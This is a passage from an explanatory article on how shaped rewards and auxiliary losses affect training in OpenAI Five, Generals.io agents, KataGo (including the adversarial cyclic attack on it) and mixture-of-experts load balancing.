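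Nobody trained a win-only agent at full scale. OpenAI took two months to train a second agent, called Rerun, from scratch with its final code. If win-only training were ten times slower, as it was in the one-hero game, it would take about 20 months on the same hardware. Rerun beat OpenAI Five in over 98% of games, although its team spirit had risen only to 0.8 and its horizon only to 360 seconds. Rerun had used the finished code from the start, so its win rate doesn't show that the lower settings were better.

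### Later comparisons

Research on a smaller game, Generals.io, shows how such a difference can change with more training. Two players build armies on a mostly hidden grid and try to capture each other's base. In *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, Straka and Schmid (2025) first trained an agent to imitate human players, then trained it further through self-play. With wins and losses as the only reward, it became so aggressive that experienced players could fend it off. Adding potential-based rewards for land, armies and castles made it more cautious, and the agent trained with them won 71.9% of games against the one trained without them.

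A year later, *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) trained an agent from scratch on wins and losses alone. The agent came first in ten consecutive weekly rankings and won 189 of 256 games against the player the community regards as the best ever. To make the reward less sparse early in training, the researchers first placed the two bases only 2 to 6 cells apart, where even random moves sometimes capture one, and then gradually moved them further apart.

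They also trained four agents with potential-based shaping and four without. After about 24 hours, the shaped agents won 75% of games against the unshaped ones. After 48 hours they won 65%, and in two of the four pairs the lead had disappeared. The aggression in the earlier study may therefore have come from too little training rather than from the win-only reward, though the two studies also used different networks and methods. In Dota 2, more training might not have closed the gap in the same way, because OpenAI's rewards could change which policy was best.

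OpenAI researchers, including some from the Dota team, had already tried using shaped rewards only at the start of training. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017), Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues trained simulated bodies to wrestle and take penalty kicks. They first rewarded basic skills such as standing and walking, then phased these rewards out over the first 10–15% of training, leaving only the rewards for the contest. OpenAI Five kept its rewards for gold and kills to the end, so it never trained on the reference objective alone.

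Removing the rewards for gold and kills might have made OpenAI Five stronger. *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025) found that in simulated drone races, agents trained with sparse competitive rewards won 91% of their races on average against agents trained in other ways. Adding a reward for competition to a denser reward did not help, and often made the agents lose more.

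### The style of the final agent

Berner and colleagues think the shaped reward probably influenced how OpenAI Five played, but they had no full-scale control to test this. The system's habits don't follow the reward in any simple way. Early in training it favoured large group fights over gathering resources, despite the reward for gold. In 2018 a professional commentator judged it about as good as the median Dota player at landing the killing blow on small units, which is a major source of gold.

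Other causes could explain some of OpenAI Five's best-known habits. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) attributes the agent's high-pressure style that summer to a special rule that gave every hero its own courier. The couriers kept bringing healing items, so heroes could keep attacking when they would normally have to retreat. The larger reward for early wins in dfarhi's version may also have contributed.

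The Register (2018) described OpenAI Five's heroes lingering outside the lair of Roshan, a powerful monster, and giving the other team time to destroy towers. Each hero received 5 points when the team took the item that Roshan drops, which brings a dead hero back to life. The researchers had also varied Roshan's health in training so that weak agents could sometimes kill it. The reward, the varying health or a lack of skill could each have caused the lingering.

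### How much error the agent tolerated

A version of OpenAI Five that beat amateur teams had a bug that gave a large negative reward for reaching level 25, then the highest level in the game. OpenAI found that training went better after it fixed this and several other bugs, but did not report the effect of this one separately. In an online comment (*jsevillamol's shortform*), jsevillamol took the episode as evidence against the view that optimization always amplifies small mistakes in an objective. It is weak evidence, because this mistake could do only limited harm. Heroes reach level 25 late in a match if at all, the penalties partly cancel when both teams get there, and a team can avoid them by winning sooner.

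In an appendix on mistakes and oddities, Berner and colleagues describe an improvement that the shaped reward did not reflect. They had briefly varied team spirit from match to match and given the network the current value as an input. When they abandoned the idea, they left 128 unneeded parameters in the network. Setting these to zero produced an agent that won about 55% of games against the unchanged one, but its shaped reward stayed about the same. They believe this is why training never set the parameters to zero. A win-only reward would have favoured the change, though such a small advantage is hard to detect in noisy results.

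The same appendix describes a failure that may have come from low team spirit. Rerun's skill began to fall once its heroes started using the Divine Rapier, a powerful item that drops when its owner dies and that anyone can then pick up. Rerun's reward fell too, so the agent was not gaining reward while getting worse at winning. When the researchers repeated the run without the item, the agent kept improving. OpenAI Five received the Rapier only after its team spirit reached 1, and it did not have this problem. The researchers suspect that an item that passes so easily between players made individual rewards too unpredictable to learn from. When rewards are fully shared, it matters less which teammate holds the item. The researchers did not report a run that tested this explanation.

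## KataGo: extra prediction targets that cut training cost

OpenAI Five's rewards for gold and kills changed which behaviour scored best. KataGo, an open-source Go program that David Wu first published in 2019, sped up training mainly through methods that did not change this. One was training its neural network to predict more about each game, such as which player would end up owning each part of the board.

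In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling its liberties, the empty intersections next to it. At the end, each player scores a point for every intersection they occupy or surround, and White typically gets 7.5 extra points for moving second.

KataGo's training follows that of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that mastered Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) without studying human games. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) describes this training as alternating between self-play and updating the network on the resulting games. For any position, the network gives a probability for each move (the policy) and an estimate of who will win (the value). *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning, says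 self-play puts the examples in a natural order from easy to hard.

The program chooses moves by tree search. Each step of the search, called a playout, follows a line of moves from the current position and adds one new position to the tree for the network to evaluate. Wherever the line can branch, KataGo takes the move c with the highest

V(c) + 1.1 P(c) √N / (1 + N(c))

V(c) is the average value of the positions searched after that move, P(c) is the move's probability under the policy, N(c) is the number of playouts that have gone through it, and N is the total number of playouts across all the available moves. The second term shrinks as a move collects playouts, so the search turns to other moves unless V(c) stays high.

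AlphaZero used 800 playouts per move. If 600 of them went through one move, the network would then learn to give that move a probability of 75%. The policy thus learns to imitate the search, and a better policy makes the next search better. The value learns from the result of the game. Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, writes the basic loss as

L = −1.5 Σ z log ẑ − Σ π log π̂ + 0.00003‖θ‖²

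where z is 1 for the actual result and 0 for the other, π is each move's share of the playouts, and ẑ and π̂ are the network's predictions. The last term keeps the parameters θ small. This loss is the reference objective.

Training this way takes a lot of compute. Facebook's ELF OpenGo, a replication of AlphaZero, used 2,000 GPUs for about two weeks, or roughly 74 GPU-years. KataGo surpassed ELF's final strength after 19 days on about 27 GPUs of the same type, or 1.4 GPU-years. When both programs used 1,600 playouts per move, KataGo won 239 of 400 games. The extra prediction targets account for only part of this fiftyfold reduction in GPU time.

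### The added predictions

Wu added these main terms to the loss:

| Prediction | Added term |
|---|---|
| The opponent's next move | −0.15 Σ π_opp log π̂_opp |
| The final owner of each intersection | −(1.5/b²) Σ o log ô |
| The exact final score difference | −0.02 Σ p(x) log p̂(x) |
| A score difference close to the final one | 0.02 Σₓ (Σ_{y<x} [p(y) − p̂(y)])² |

The target π_opp is the search's distribution over moves on the opponent's next turn. In the ownership term, o records who owns each intersection at the end of the game, and b is the width of the board. Dividing by b² turns the sum over intersections into an average, which has a weight of 1.5, the same as the prediction of the winner.

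If Black wins by 3.5 points, the exact-score term depends only on how much probability the network gave to 3.5. The other score term is larger when the prediction is further off. It adds 0.04 to the loss if the network put all its probability on 5.5, and 0.54 if it put it all on 30.5.

Wu mostly guessed the weights of the extra loss terms, aiming for gradients 10% to 40% as large as those of the main terms, and could do only a few test runs to adjust them.

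The ownership target helps because the result of a game gives little information about what went wrong. Suppose Black loses because White captures a group in one corner that the network had judged safe. Training only on the result lowers the network's estimate of Black's chances but doesn't identify which part of the board caused the loss. The network may need many games, with different positions elsewhere on the board, to isolate the corner as the cause.

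With the ownership target, a single game shows that the network misjudged the corner. Suppose the corner covers 30 intersections, and the network wrongly gave Black a 95% chance of owning each of them but was right, with the same confidence, about the other 331. Each corner intersection then adds about 3 to the sum, and each of the others adds about 0.05. The corner is 8% of the board but produces about 84% of the ownership loss, so most of the correction concerns the network's judgment of that corner.

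Wu suggests that when an outcome is the sum or combination of smaller events, predicting those events is generally likely to help. In Go, the final ownership of the board and the extra points for White completely determine the winner. The opponent's reply isn't directly linked to the result in this way, but predicting it gives the network more to learn from each position. Yuandong Tian and Yan Zhu had already used a similar target for Darkforest, a Facebook program that learned from existing games.

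KataGo's auxiliary losses train the network to predict facts about the game, whereas some language models use auxiliary losses to spread work evenly across hardware. Like the image prediction in the maze example, KataGo's losses do not reward any move, but they could still change how the network plays by changing what it learns.

### The ablation runs

To measure the effect of each technique, Wu trained more networks for about two days each, removing one component per run and leaving the other settings unchanged. The table compares these ablation runs after equal amounts of self-play computation. The slowdown is the amount of training a run needed to reach its rating, divided by the amount the main run needed to reach the same rating.

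| Component removed | Elo rating | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| None (main run) | 1329 | 1.00 |
| Ownership and score targets | 1139 | 1.65 |
| Opponent-reply target | 1255 | 1.30 |
| Layers that pool information from the whole board | 1153 | 1.60 |
| Go-specific inputs and minor optimizations | 1168 | 1.55 |
| Varying the number of playouts between moves | 1242 | 1.37 |
| Forced playouts for unlikely moves, with the wasted ones removed from the policy target | 1276 | 1.25 |

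Based on its Elo lead of 190 points, the main run would be expected to win about 75% of games against the run without ownership and score targets. Its lead over the run without the reply target was 74 points, which corresponds to winning about 60% of games.

If the effects multiply, the auxiliary targets together made training about 2.1 times faster, and the other four components made it about 4.2 times faster. The product of all six is about 9.1, well short of 50. Wu suspects that 9.1 is an underestimate because several techniques were still becoming more useful when the short runs ended. Wu attributes some of the remaining gap to differences in infrastructure and implementation.

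The ownership and score targets still helped at the end of these runs, when the networks played at about the level of human professionals. The reply target made little difference early on but more later. There was only one run for each component, so we can't tell from the table how much of a difference came from chance. The ratings also measure only strength, so they wouldn't reveal a change in style or a rare blunder that ordinary opponents never provoke.

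### Playing for points as well as for the win

The score prediction has a second use, which does change what KataGo pursues. In an appendix on score maximization, Wu explains that the search maximizes the sum of two quantities. One is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The other depends on the final score difference x:

u_score = c · (2/π) arctan((x − x₀)/b)

At the start of each search, KataGo sets x₀ to its current estimate of the score difference. The constant c was 0.5 for the first two days of the main run and 0.4 afterwards. Wu, posting as lightvector in the Go forum thread *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?*, likewise described KataGo's goal as a win-loss utility plus a score utility.

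Suppose KataGo predicts that it will win by 10 points and has a move that makes this certain. Another move will probably win by 20, but might lose by 10. A program that maximizes only its chance of winning takes the certain win. With c at 0.4, the extra 10 points add about 0.12 to a move's value, so the formula rates the riskier move higher if its chance of losing is below about 5%. Because the arctangent levels off, much larger margins add little more, and a certain win is always rated higher than a certain loss.

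Wu added the score term to make KataGo more useful for analysing human games and for handicap games, in which the weaker player starts with extra stones. A program that maximizes only its chance of winning values a half-point win as much as a 30-point win. AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, often gave points away at the end of games it was winning. Such a program also has little basis for choosing a move when it starts far behind, because almost every move has the same tiny chance of winning. The score term lets KataGo look for moves that reduce the deficit.

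The score term changed the goal mainly to make the program more useful, so it is not an objective edit in the sense used here, although Wu notes that score gives the program something to learn from in positions that are already won or lost. The term also affected training, because the policy learned to imitate a search that valued points. No ablation run tested the term separately, and Wu does not say whether the run without score targets kept it, so the slowdown factor of 1.65 may include some of its effect.

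### An attack that beats KataGo

In 2022, researchers found that a much weaker program could reliably beat KataGo. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained this adversary against a fixed copy of KataGo, and it learned only from its own moves. When searching, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo. As it started to win, it moved on to stronger versions, and then to versions that searched more.

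The adversary began with random parameters and lost almost every game at first. It could still learn from those games because the researchers had kept KataGo's auxiliary losses, which provide a training signal no matter who wins.

The first adversary was trained with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It secured one corner and left scattered stones elsewhere. KataGo treated those stones as already captured, so it passed, but under the rules it was using, territory that still contains enemy stones does not count. The adversary then passed too, ending the game. KataGo's score prediction, an auxiliary target, was as wrong as its prediction of the winner. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo predicted after its last move that it was ahead by 134.5 points on average, but it lost by about 86 when the adversary passed.

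Wang and colleagues blocked this trick by forbidding KataGo to pass while passing could still affect the result, and then trained a second adversary. It builds a small group, lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo often predicts a win with over 99% confidence until just before the capture. Training this cyclic adversary took about 2,223 GPU-days, 14% of KataGo's training compute. Its results depended on how many positions, or visits, KataGo searched per move:

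| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 72% |

The results at the two highest settings come from 50 games each. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. The adversary loses to amateurs, so it is exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo rather than playing Go well in general.

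### Programs without the extra targets

KataGo's training shortcuts could plausibly contribute to its misjudgment of large ring-shaped groups. The ownership target, for instance, might encourage the network to judge groups by quick local rules that fail on a large ring. It might also help correct this, because when a ring is captured, the network's ownership predictions have a large error at the points it misjudged.

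The best evidence comes from ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero, two programs that follow AlphaZero more closely than KataGo does. Wu believed KataGo was the first program to publicly use ownership and score targets in self-play training for Go, and the first to add the opponent-reply target to AlphaZero's method. Even the best human players almost never beat ELF or Leela Zero, but the cyclic adversary, without any further training, beat Leela Zero in 8 of 132 games (6.1%) and ELF in 5 of 142 (3.5%).

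One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games and used it to beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move. The same player won 14 of 15 games against an independently run KataGo bot. Other people have since used the attack against ELF, Leela Zero, Sai and Tencent's FineArt. Because FineArt is closed-source, the attack's success against it is weaker evidence about the role of any particular prediction target.

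These results show that a program can have this weakness without KataGo's auxiliary targets, but not whether the targets make the weakness better or worse. The adversary's much lower win rates against ELF and Leela Zero do not settle this, because it had trained only against KataGo and still used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' replies. Attacks can transfer poorly even between versions of KataGo. When the researchers adapted the cyclic adversary to a newer version, its win rate against the original version fell from 97.3% to 55.8%.

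A fairer test would train new adversaries, with equal compute, against two networks that differ only in their auxiliary targets. Wu's ablation run without ownership and score targets could have supplied one of these networks. That run took roughly 40 GPU-days, a small fraction of the compute used to train the cyclic adversary. Neither Wu nor Wang and colleagues report this comparison. Results from such short runs might not apply to the full-strength program, because Wang and colleagues found that KataGo's weaknesses changed during training.

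Wang and colleagues also state that KataGo's modifications protect it from some known weaknesses. An appendix, based largely on discussions with Wu, attributes this protection to changes other than the auxiliary targets. One weakness involved ladders, long zigzag chases whose outcome can depend on a stone at the far side of the board. KataGo receives the outcome from a separate hand-written algorithm. It also receives liberty counts, which help it avoid overlooking captures of large groups, and it trained on a collection of complicated opening variations.

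Wu hypothesizes that the network counts liberties by passing information along a group, and that in a ring it doesn't detect when the information has returned to its starting point. It would then count the same liberties repeatedly and evaluate the group as safe. Large rings are also rare in ordinary games, so there are few training examples in which the game result or the ownership target could correct the mistake.

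### Attempts at a defence

In December 2022, Wu changed KataGo's training so that about 0.08% of self-play games started from positions where the cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 400 games against the new network when it used search. But after another 1,155 GPU-days of training, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits and 17.5% at 100,000.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of KataGo. A new cyclic adversary beat the December 2023 network in 65% of games at 4,096 visits. *Beyond the Board*, a summary from FAR.AI, the research institute behind the study, reports that it won 27% at 65,536 visits. Another adversary beat the May 2024 network in 56% of games at 65,536 visits. The researchers also found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no benefit and could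 not legally recapture in time. An attack exploiting this weakness won 91% of games against the December network at 512 visits.

They then trained KataGo against an adversary and the adversary against the improved KataGo, alternating for nine rounds. The final defender usually beat the adversaries it had trained against, but the last adversary, trained in response to it, won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. A separately trained adversary, which used less than 5% of the defender's training compute, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

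Tseng and colleagues also tested whether the type of network caused the weakness. KataGo's convolutional network combines information mainly from neighbouring intersections, so it might have trouble recognizing a large ring. They trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can connect distant parts of the board directly. A cyclic adversary adapted to this program still won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. They concluded that convolutional networks were not the cause and that self-play was a likely remaining candidate. Their training method was otherwise similar to KataGo's, so this result doesn't separate the effect of self-play from that of the auxiliary targets.

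Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, found that a network's architecture still affects how vulnerable it is to the cyclic attack. They trained a convolutional network and a hybrid with some transformer layers on a million games between strong human players. Each network then played the cyclic adversary from positions that already contained a ring. The attack succeeded in 70% of games against the convolutional network and 24% against the hybrid.

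The convolutional network's failures suggest that the weakness can arise without self-play, since neither network learned that way. Both networks predicted ownership, yet one resisted the attack much better than the other. Because both had this target, the comparison does not isolate its effect.

Work on KataGo's blind spots continued through 2025, according to KataGo's *Extra Networks* page. In August 2026, the KataGo project began switching its self-play to transformer networks. It describes them as stronger and more efficient than its earlier networks, but its announcements give no results against cyclic attacks.

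## Load-balancing losses in mixture-of-experts models

Developers of many large language models add an auxiliary loss that spreads work evenly across the parts of a model, partly to keep the hardware that runs those parts busy. Unlike KataGo's auxiliary targets, which helped its network learn about Go, this loss is unrelated to language.

In an ordinary language model, called a dense model, every token passes through all the parameters in each layer. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the feedforward network, the largest part of an ordinary layer, with many smaller networks called experts. A small component called the router chooses a few experts for each token, and only those process it. The model can therefore have many more parameters without needing more computation per token.

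The router stores a vector e_i for each expert i. If the vector u represents the current token, the router calculates a score s_i from the dot product of u and e_i, which is larger when the two point in similar directions. It selects the K experts with the highest scores, and the layer outputs

u + Σ s_i E_i(u)

where the sum runs over the selected experts and E_i(u) is the output of expert i.

*OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024) describes an open mixture-of-experts model from Ai2. Each layer has 64 experts and uses 8 of them per token, so a token passes through only 1.3 billion of the model's 6.9 billion parameters. In a controlled test, a model of this design needed about a third as many training tokens to match a dense model with the same number of active parameters. It processed each token more slowly, so training time fell only by about half.

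Developers usually place the experts on different GPUs, and the next layer can't start until every GPU has finished. Suppose four GPUs hold one expert each, and 1,000 tokens arrive, each going to one expert. If every expert gets 250 tokens, the layer takes as long as one GPU needs to process 250 tokens. If one expert gets 700 and the others get 100 each, the layer takes 2.8 times as long, and three of the GPUs are idle for about 86% of that time.

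### How the loss works

The standard load-balancing loss is

αN Σ f_i P_i

where N is the number of experts, f_i is the fraction of tokens in a batch that the router sends to expert i, and P_i is the average probability it gives that expert. The weight α is often 0.01. Developers add the result to the usual loss for predicting the next token. With four experts, one expert per token and α = 0.01, it has these values:

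| Routing | f | P | N Σ f_i P_i | Added to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.25 each | 0.25 each | 1.00 | 0.0100 |
| Skewed | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 2.08 | 0.0208 |
| Collapsed | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 3.88 | 0.0388 |

The fractions f_i come from counting tokens, so a tiny change in the parameters normally leaves them as they are. The gradient comes from the probabilities instead. If p_j is the probability that the router gives expert j for a particular token, the gradient with respect to that expert's score, before the router converts scores to probabilities, is proportional to

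p_j (f_j − Σ f_i p_i)

For a token with the skewed probabilities in the table, the gradient is 0.126 for the busy expert's score and −0.042 for each of the other three. Gradient descent therefore lowers the busy expert's score and raises the others, and the four changes add up to zero. If all the f_i are equal, the gradient is zero.

This formula does not depend on which expert would predict the next token best. Suppose a batch is mostly computer code and the busy expert is the best one at code. The language-modelling gradient raises that expert's score for those tokens, while the gradient from the balancing loss lowers it. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) calls these unwanted gradients from the balancing loss interference gradients.

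The interference extends beyond the router. Jiang, Bordelon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Experts Layers* that the balancing loss sends gradients to all the parameters, so the first layer may change to even out the load in the tenth. They also note that the loss can fall below its value for balanced routing. For example, suppose there are two experts, and three quarters of the tokens prefer the first by 51% to 49%, while the rest give the second a probability of 100%. The sum N Σ f_i P_i is then about 0.88, compared with 1 for an even split. In practice the loss usually evens out the load, but it is only an approximate measure of balance.

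### Training without the loss

The reference objective here is next-token prediction alone, with the same mixture-of-experts model. A developer with unlimited compute would not mind idle GPUs, but might still want the balancing loss because without it the model may end up using only a few of its experts. *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Han and Zhong, 2026) describes a cycle in which the router selects the experts with the most training more often, so those experts get still more training and the others fall further behind.

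Muennighoff and colleagues trained one model with the balancing loss at a weight of 0.01 and another without it, then compared how well the two predicted text, leaving out the balancing term. The model with the balancing loss did better on both training and validation data (text held out from training), and its advantage appeared within a few billion tokens. In the first layer of the other model, the router initially sent every token to one expert. It later began using a second, but the rest stayed almost unused while still taking up GPU memory.

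So training on the reference objective alone gave a worse model, even when measured by that objective. Next-token prediction does not reward collapse, since a model that uses all its experts can predict text better. But an expert that receives no tokens gets no gradient from the prediction loss, so it cannot improve and start receiving them. The balancing loss helped gradient descent find a better solution that the reference objective also allowed. Muennighoff and colleagues tried only one weight for the balancing loss, and they still consider removing it an important direction for research, because forcing roughly equal use of all experts may keep the experts from specializing.

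Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 0.01 for α, the weight on the load-balancing loss. Low values left the load very uneven, and high values made the model noticeably worse at predicting text.

### Balancing with a bias

Wang and colleagues, a team from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and Peking University, proposed balancing the load without a loss. They give each expert a bias b_i, initially zero, and select the K experts with the highest values of s_i + b_i. After each batch, they update the bias by

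b_i ← b_i + u · sign(c̄ − c_i)

where c_i is the number of tokens the expert received, c̄ is the average over all experts, and u is a small step, usually 0.001 (here u is a number, not the token's vector). An expert with too many tokens becomes slightly less likely to be selected next time. The bias affects only the selection. The selected experts' outputs still have the original scores s_i as weights, and no gradient passes through the bias.

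They trained models with about 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, on 100 billion and 200 billion tokens. The table gives perplexity, a measure of prediction error. A perplexity of 9.5 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 9.5 equally likely tokens. Overload is how far the busiest expert's load exceeds an even share, averaged over layers.

| Model | Balancing method | Perplexity | Overload |
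|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | Auxiliary loss | 9.56 | 72% |
| 1 billion | Bias | 9.50 | 4% |
| 3 billion | Auxiliary loss | 7.97 | 52% |
| 3 billion | Bias | 7.92 | 4% |

The bias reduced perplexity by about 0.6% at both sizes and made the load much more even. However, the researchers tuned the step size for the bias, but chose the weight of the auxiliary loss (0.001) as a compromise between prediction and balance.

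Han and Zhong tuned both methods. They trained 216 models with about 1 billion parameters each, covering four balancing schemes, and kept the settings that predicted held-out text best. The bias gave a validation loss of 3.654, against 3.690 for the auxiliary loss, so its perplexity was about 3.6% lower. This time the auxiliary loss spread the load more evenly, with an imbalance of 0.074 against 0.089. Its best weight was 1, a thousand times the weight Wang and colleagues used, which could explain the more even load. Han and Zhong also measured imbalance as the average deviation over all experts, while Wang and colleagues measured the overload of the busiest expert.

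A comparison at a larger scale favours the auxiliary loss. In *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training*, Teng, Li and Wen (2026) trained models with 10.3 billion parameters. The model with the auxiliary loss averaged 66.3% on seven benchmarks, and the one with the bias averaged 64.3%. At 746 million parameters, the averages were 54.0% and 50.8%. The researchers suspect that small batches hurt the bias method at the smaller size. For the larger model, they tuned the bias separately with a larger batch and used a step of 0.01. When Wang and colleagues tried that step, the load fluctuated late in training.

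Another method, expert choice, has each expert select a fixed number of tokens, which guarantees balance. But whether an expert selects a token depends on later tokens, which the model is supposed to predict. Wang and colleagues calculated that a nine-layer model with 16 experts could leak about 50 bits per token this way, enough to identify the next token. They avoid such leaks by using only earlier batches to update the bias. Muennighoff and colleagues found that expert choice ran about 20% faster than letting tokens select experts, but gave worse results for the same number of training tokens.

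### Router vectors that point the same way

In May 2026, Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, compared what the two methods do to the router itself. They trained two models with about 1 billion parameters from the same starting point on 50 billion tokens, one with the auxiliary loss and one with the bias. They then measured the cosine similarity between the experts' router vectors, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. The averages for three of the nine layers were:

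| Layer | Auxiliary loss | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Fifth | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| Ninth | 0.57 | 0.13 |

On average, the vectors were nearly three times more similar with the auxiliary loss. As the vectors become more alike, the experts' scores for a token differ less, which leaves the router with less information for choosing between experts.

Ahrac and colleagues explain the difference by tracing the gradients. Under the prediction loss, a token changes only the router vectors of the experts that process it. Each change is in the direction of the token's vector, so a router vector gradually becomes a summary of the tokens its expert has handled. The balancing loss depends on the probabilities of all the experts, so every token changes every router vector. Token vectors tend to share an average direction, and the researchers argue that the router vectors drift together in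 that direction.

The auxiliary-loss run also included a router z-loss, which could produce the same result. Developers use this penalty on large scores to keep training stable. For any one token, the z-loss pushes all the scores in the same direction, so it moves all the router vectors the same way. The balancing loss raises some scores and lowers others by amounts that cancel, as in the four-expert example. But the optimizer rescales the update for each parameter, so the changes may not cancel in practice, and the explanation from Ahrac and colleagues remains possible. A run with the balancing loss but no z-loss would help separate the two effects.

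The difference in geometry had little effect on prediction. On one set of held-out web text, perplexity was 20.54 with the auxiliary loss and 20.40 with the bias. The link between routers and experts also remains to some extent in models trained with both extra losses. In OLMoE, for instance, an expert responds more strongly to a token when the router gives that expert a higher score for it.

### Balancing over more text

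How much text the balancing loss covers may matter more than whether a developer uses a loss or a bias. Developers divide each training batch into micro-batches, which different GPUs process. A micro-batch may hold only a few sequences of text, often from a single field such as law or programming. In *Demons in the Detail*, a study led by Alibaba's Qwen team, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) observe that most open-source training software calculates the balancing loss within each micro-batch and then averages the results.

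Suppose one micro-batch contains code and another contains novels. The router splits the code equally between experts A and B, and the novels equally between C and D. Across both micro-batches, each expert receives a quarter of the tokens, so N Σ f_i P_i is 1. Within each micro-batch, two experts receive half the tokens each and the other two receive none, so the value is 2. The usual calculation, which is done within each micro-batch, therefore penalizes useful specialization even though the total load is even.

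Qiu and colleagues instead counted each expert's tokens across the whole batch, or as much of it as the hardware allowed. This requires the GPUs to exchange only one number per expert. MMLU, in the last column, is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model and training tokens | Sequences balanced together | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion parameters, 120 billion tokens | 4 → 512 | 8.167 → 8.038 | 41.6% → 43.5% |
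| 3.4 billion parameters, 400 billion tokens | 4 → 512 | 7.347 → 7.198 | 49.0% → 49.8% |
| 15 billion parameters, 400 billion tokens | 16 → 512 | 5.778 → 5.603 | 60.0% → 60.8% |
| 43 billion parameters, 120 billion tokens | 8 → 128 | 5.862 → 5.779 | 55.0% → 57.3% |

The larger count helped because it covered more varied text, not because it was less noisy. The researchers tested this by calculating the loss from a random sample, no larger than one micro-batch, of tokens from the whole batch. Perplexity for the first model was 8.041, almost the same as with the full batch. Reducing the weight of the ordinary micro-batch loss helped much less, with a perplexity of 8.154 at best.

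The experts also specialized more when the load was balanced over the whole batch. With micro-batch balancing, no expert handled more than 15% of the tokens in the code, mathematics or English literature samples. With whole-batch balancing, many experts handled more than 20% of the mathematics tokens. The router sent several kinds of Chinese text to similar sets of experts, which barely overlapped with those for code. Qiu and colleagues caution that they measured specialization mainly by how often the router selected each expert.

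The choice of loss early in training had lasting effects. A model balanced within micro-batches for all 100,000 steps reached a perplexity of 7.383, against 7.199 with balancing over the whole batch. Switching to the whole batch after only 10,000 steps gave 7.283, which recovered a little over half of the difference. The researchers attribute this to the router settling early on which experts handle which tokens. A developer who used the stricter micro-batch loss to speed up the start of training, then relaxed it, would therefore still end up with a higher perplexity than if they had balanced over the whole batch throughout.

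Micro-batch balancing saves some time because it keeps the work evenly spread across GPUs from moment to moment. For the largest model, a training step took 1.55 seconds with micro-batch balancing and 1.64 seconds, or 5.8% longer, with balancing over a wider batch. Adding back a micro-batch loss at 1% of the main loss's weight cut the step to 1.59 seconds and raised perplexity only from 5.779 to 5.795.

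These results suggest that the bias method may have done better in Wang and colleagues' comparison partly because it balanced load over more text, and not only because it avoided interference gradients. They define their auxiliary loss over a single sequence, while their bias responds to the load over a whole batch. When Qiu and colleagues applied both methods to 512 sequences, the auxiliary loss did slightly better, with a perplexity of 8.038 against 8.080 for the bias. Over four sequences, the bias did considerably worse, at 8.521 against 8.167 for the auxiliary loss. The two methods also used different functions to calculate the router's scores, so the small difference at 512 sequences is not strong evidence that either method is better.

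### Large models in 2026

Several of the largest open models still use some form of balancing loss. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a family of models that combine the bias method with a slight balancing loss, which is meant to prevent extreme imbalance within each sequence. In the models' first few layers, a fixed formula assigns each token to experts based on the token's identity, so these assignments are not learned.

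*The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026), a survey written with AI assistance, reports that the earlier DeepSeek-V3 also combined the bias with a very weak balancing loss computed within each sequence. It says that Qwen3-235B balances load over larger batches, the method its team had tested.

A weak loss within sequences seems to do little harm. Ahrac and colleagues tested one modelled on DeepSeek-V3's alongside the bias, and perplexity on web text rose from 20.40 to 20.44. The busiest expert's overload rose slightly, from 8% to 10%. The loss is meant to prevent extreme imbalance within individual sequences, and this overload measure doesn't show whether it did.

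Teng and colleagues argue that giving experts equal work does not make them equally good. Their training method puts more weight on experts with high prediction losses, so that predictions worsen less when the router sends a token to a second-best expert. It raised the benchmark average of the 10.3-billion-parameter model from 66.3% to 67.7%. The method keeps the standard balancing loss, and removing that loss lowered the smaller model's average from 55.2% to 54.5%. The researchers did not train their ordinary baseline without the balancing loss, so their experiment does not repeat the OLMoE control run.

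### Honesty and refusals

These comparisons of balancing methods cover prediction, benchmark scores, load, specialization and router geometry, but not behaviour such as honesty or refusals. Muennighoff and colleagues tested the finished OLMoE chat model on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmful requests but not harmless ones that sound similar. The chat model scored 82.6 out of 100, but they report no XSTest score for the model trained without the balancing loss.

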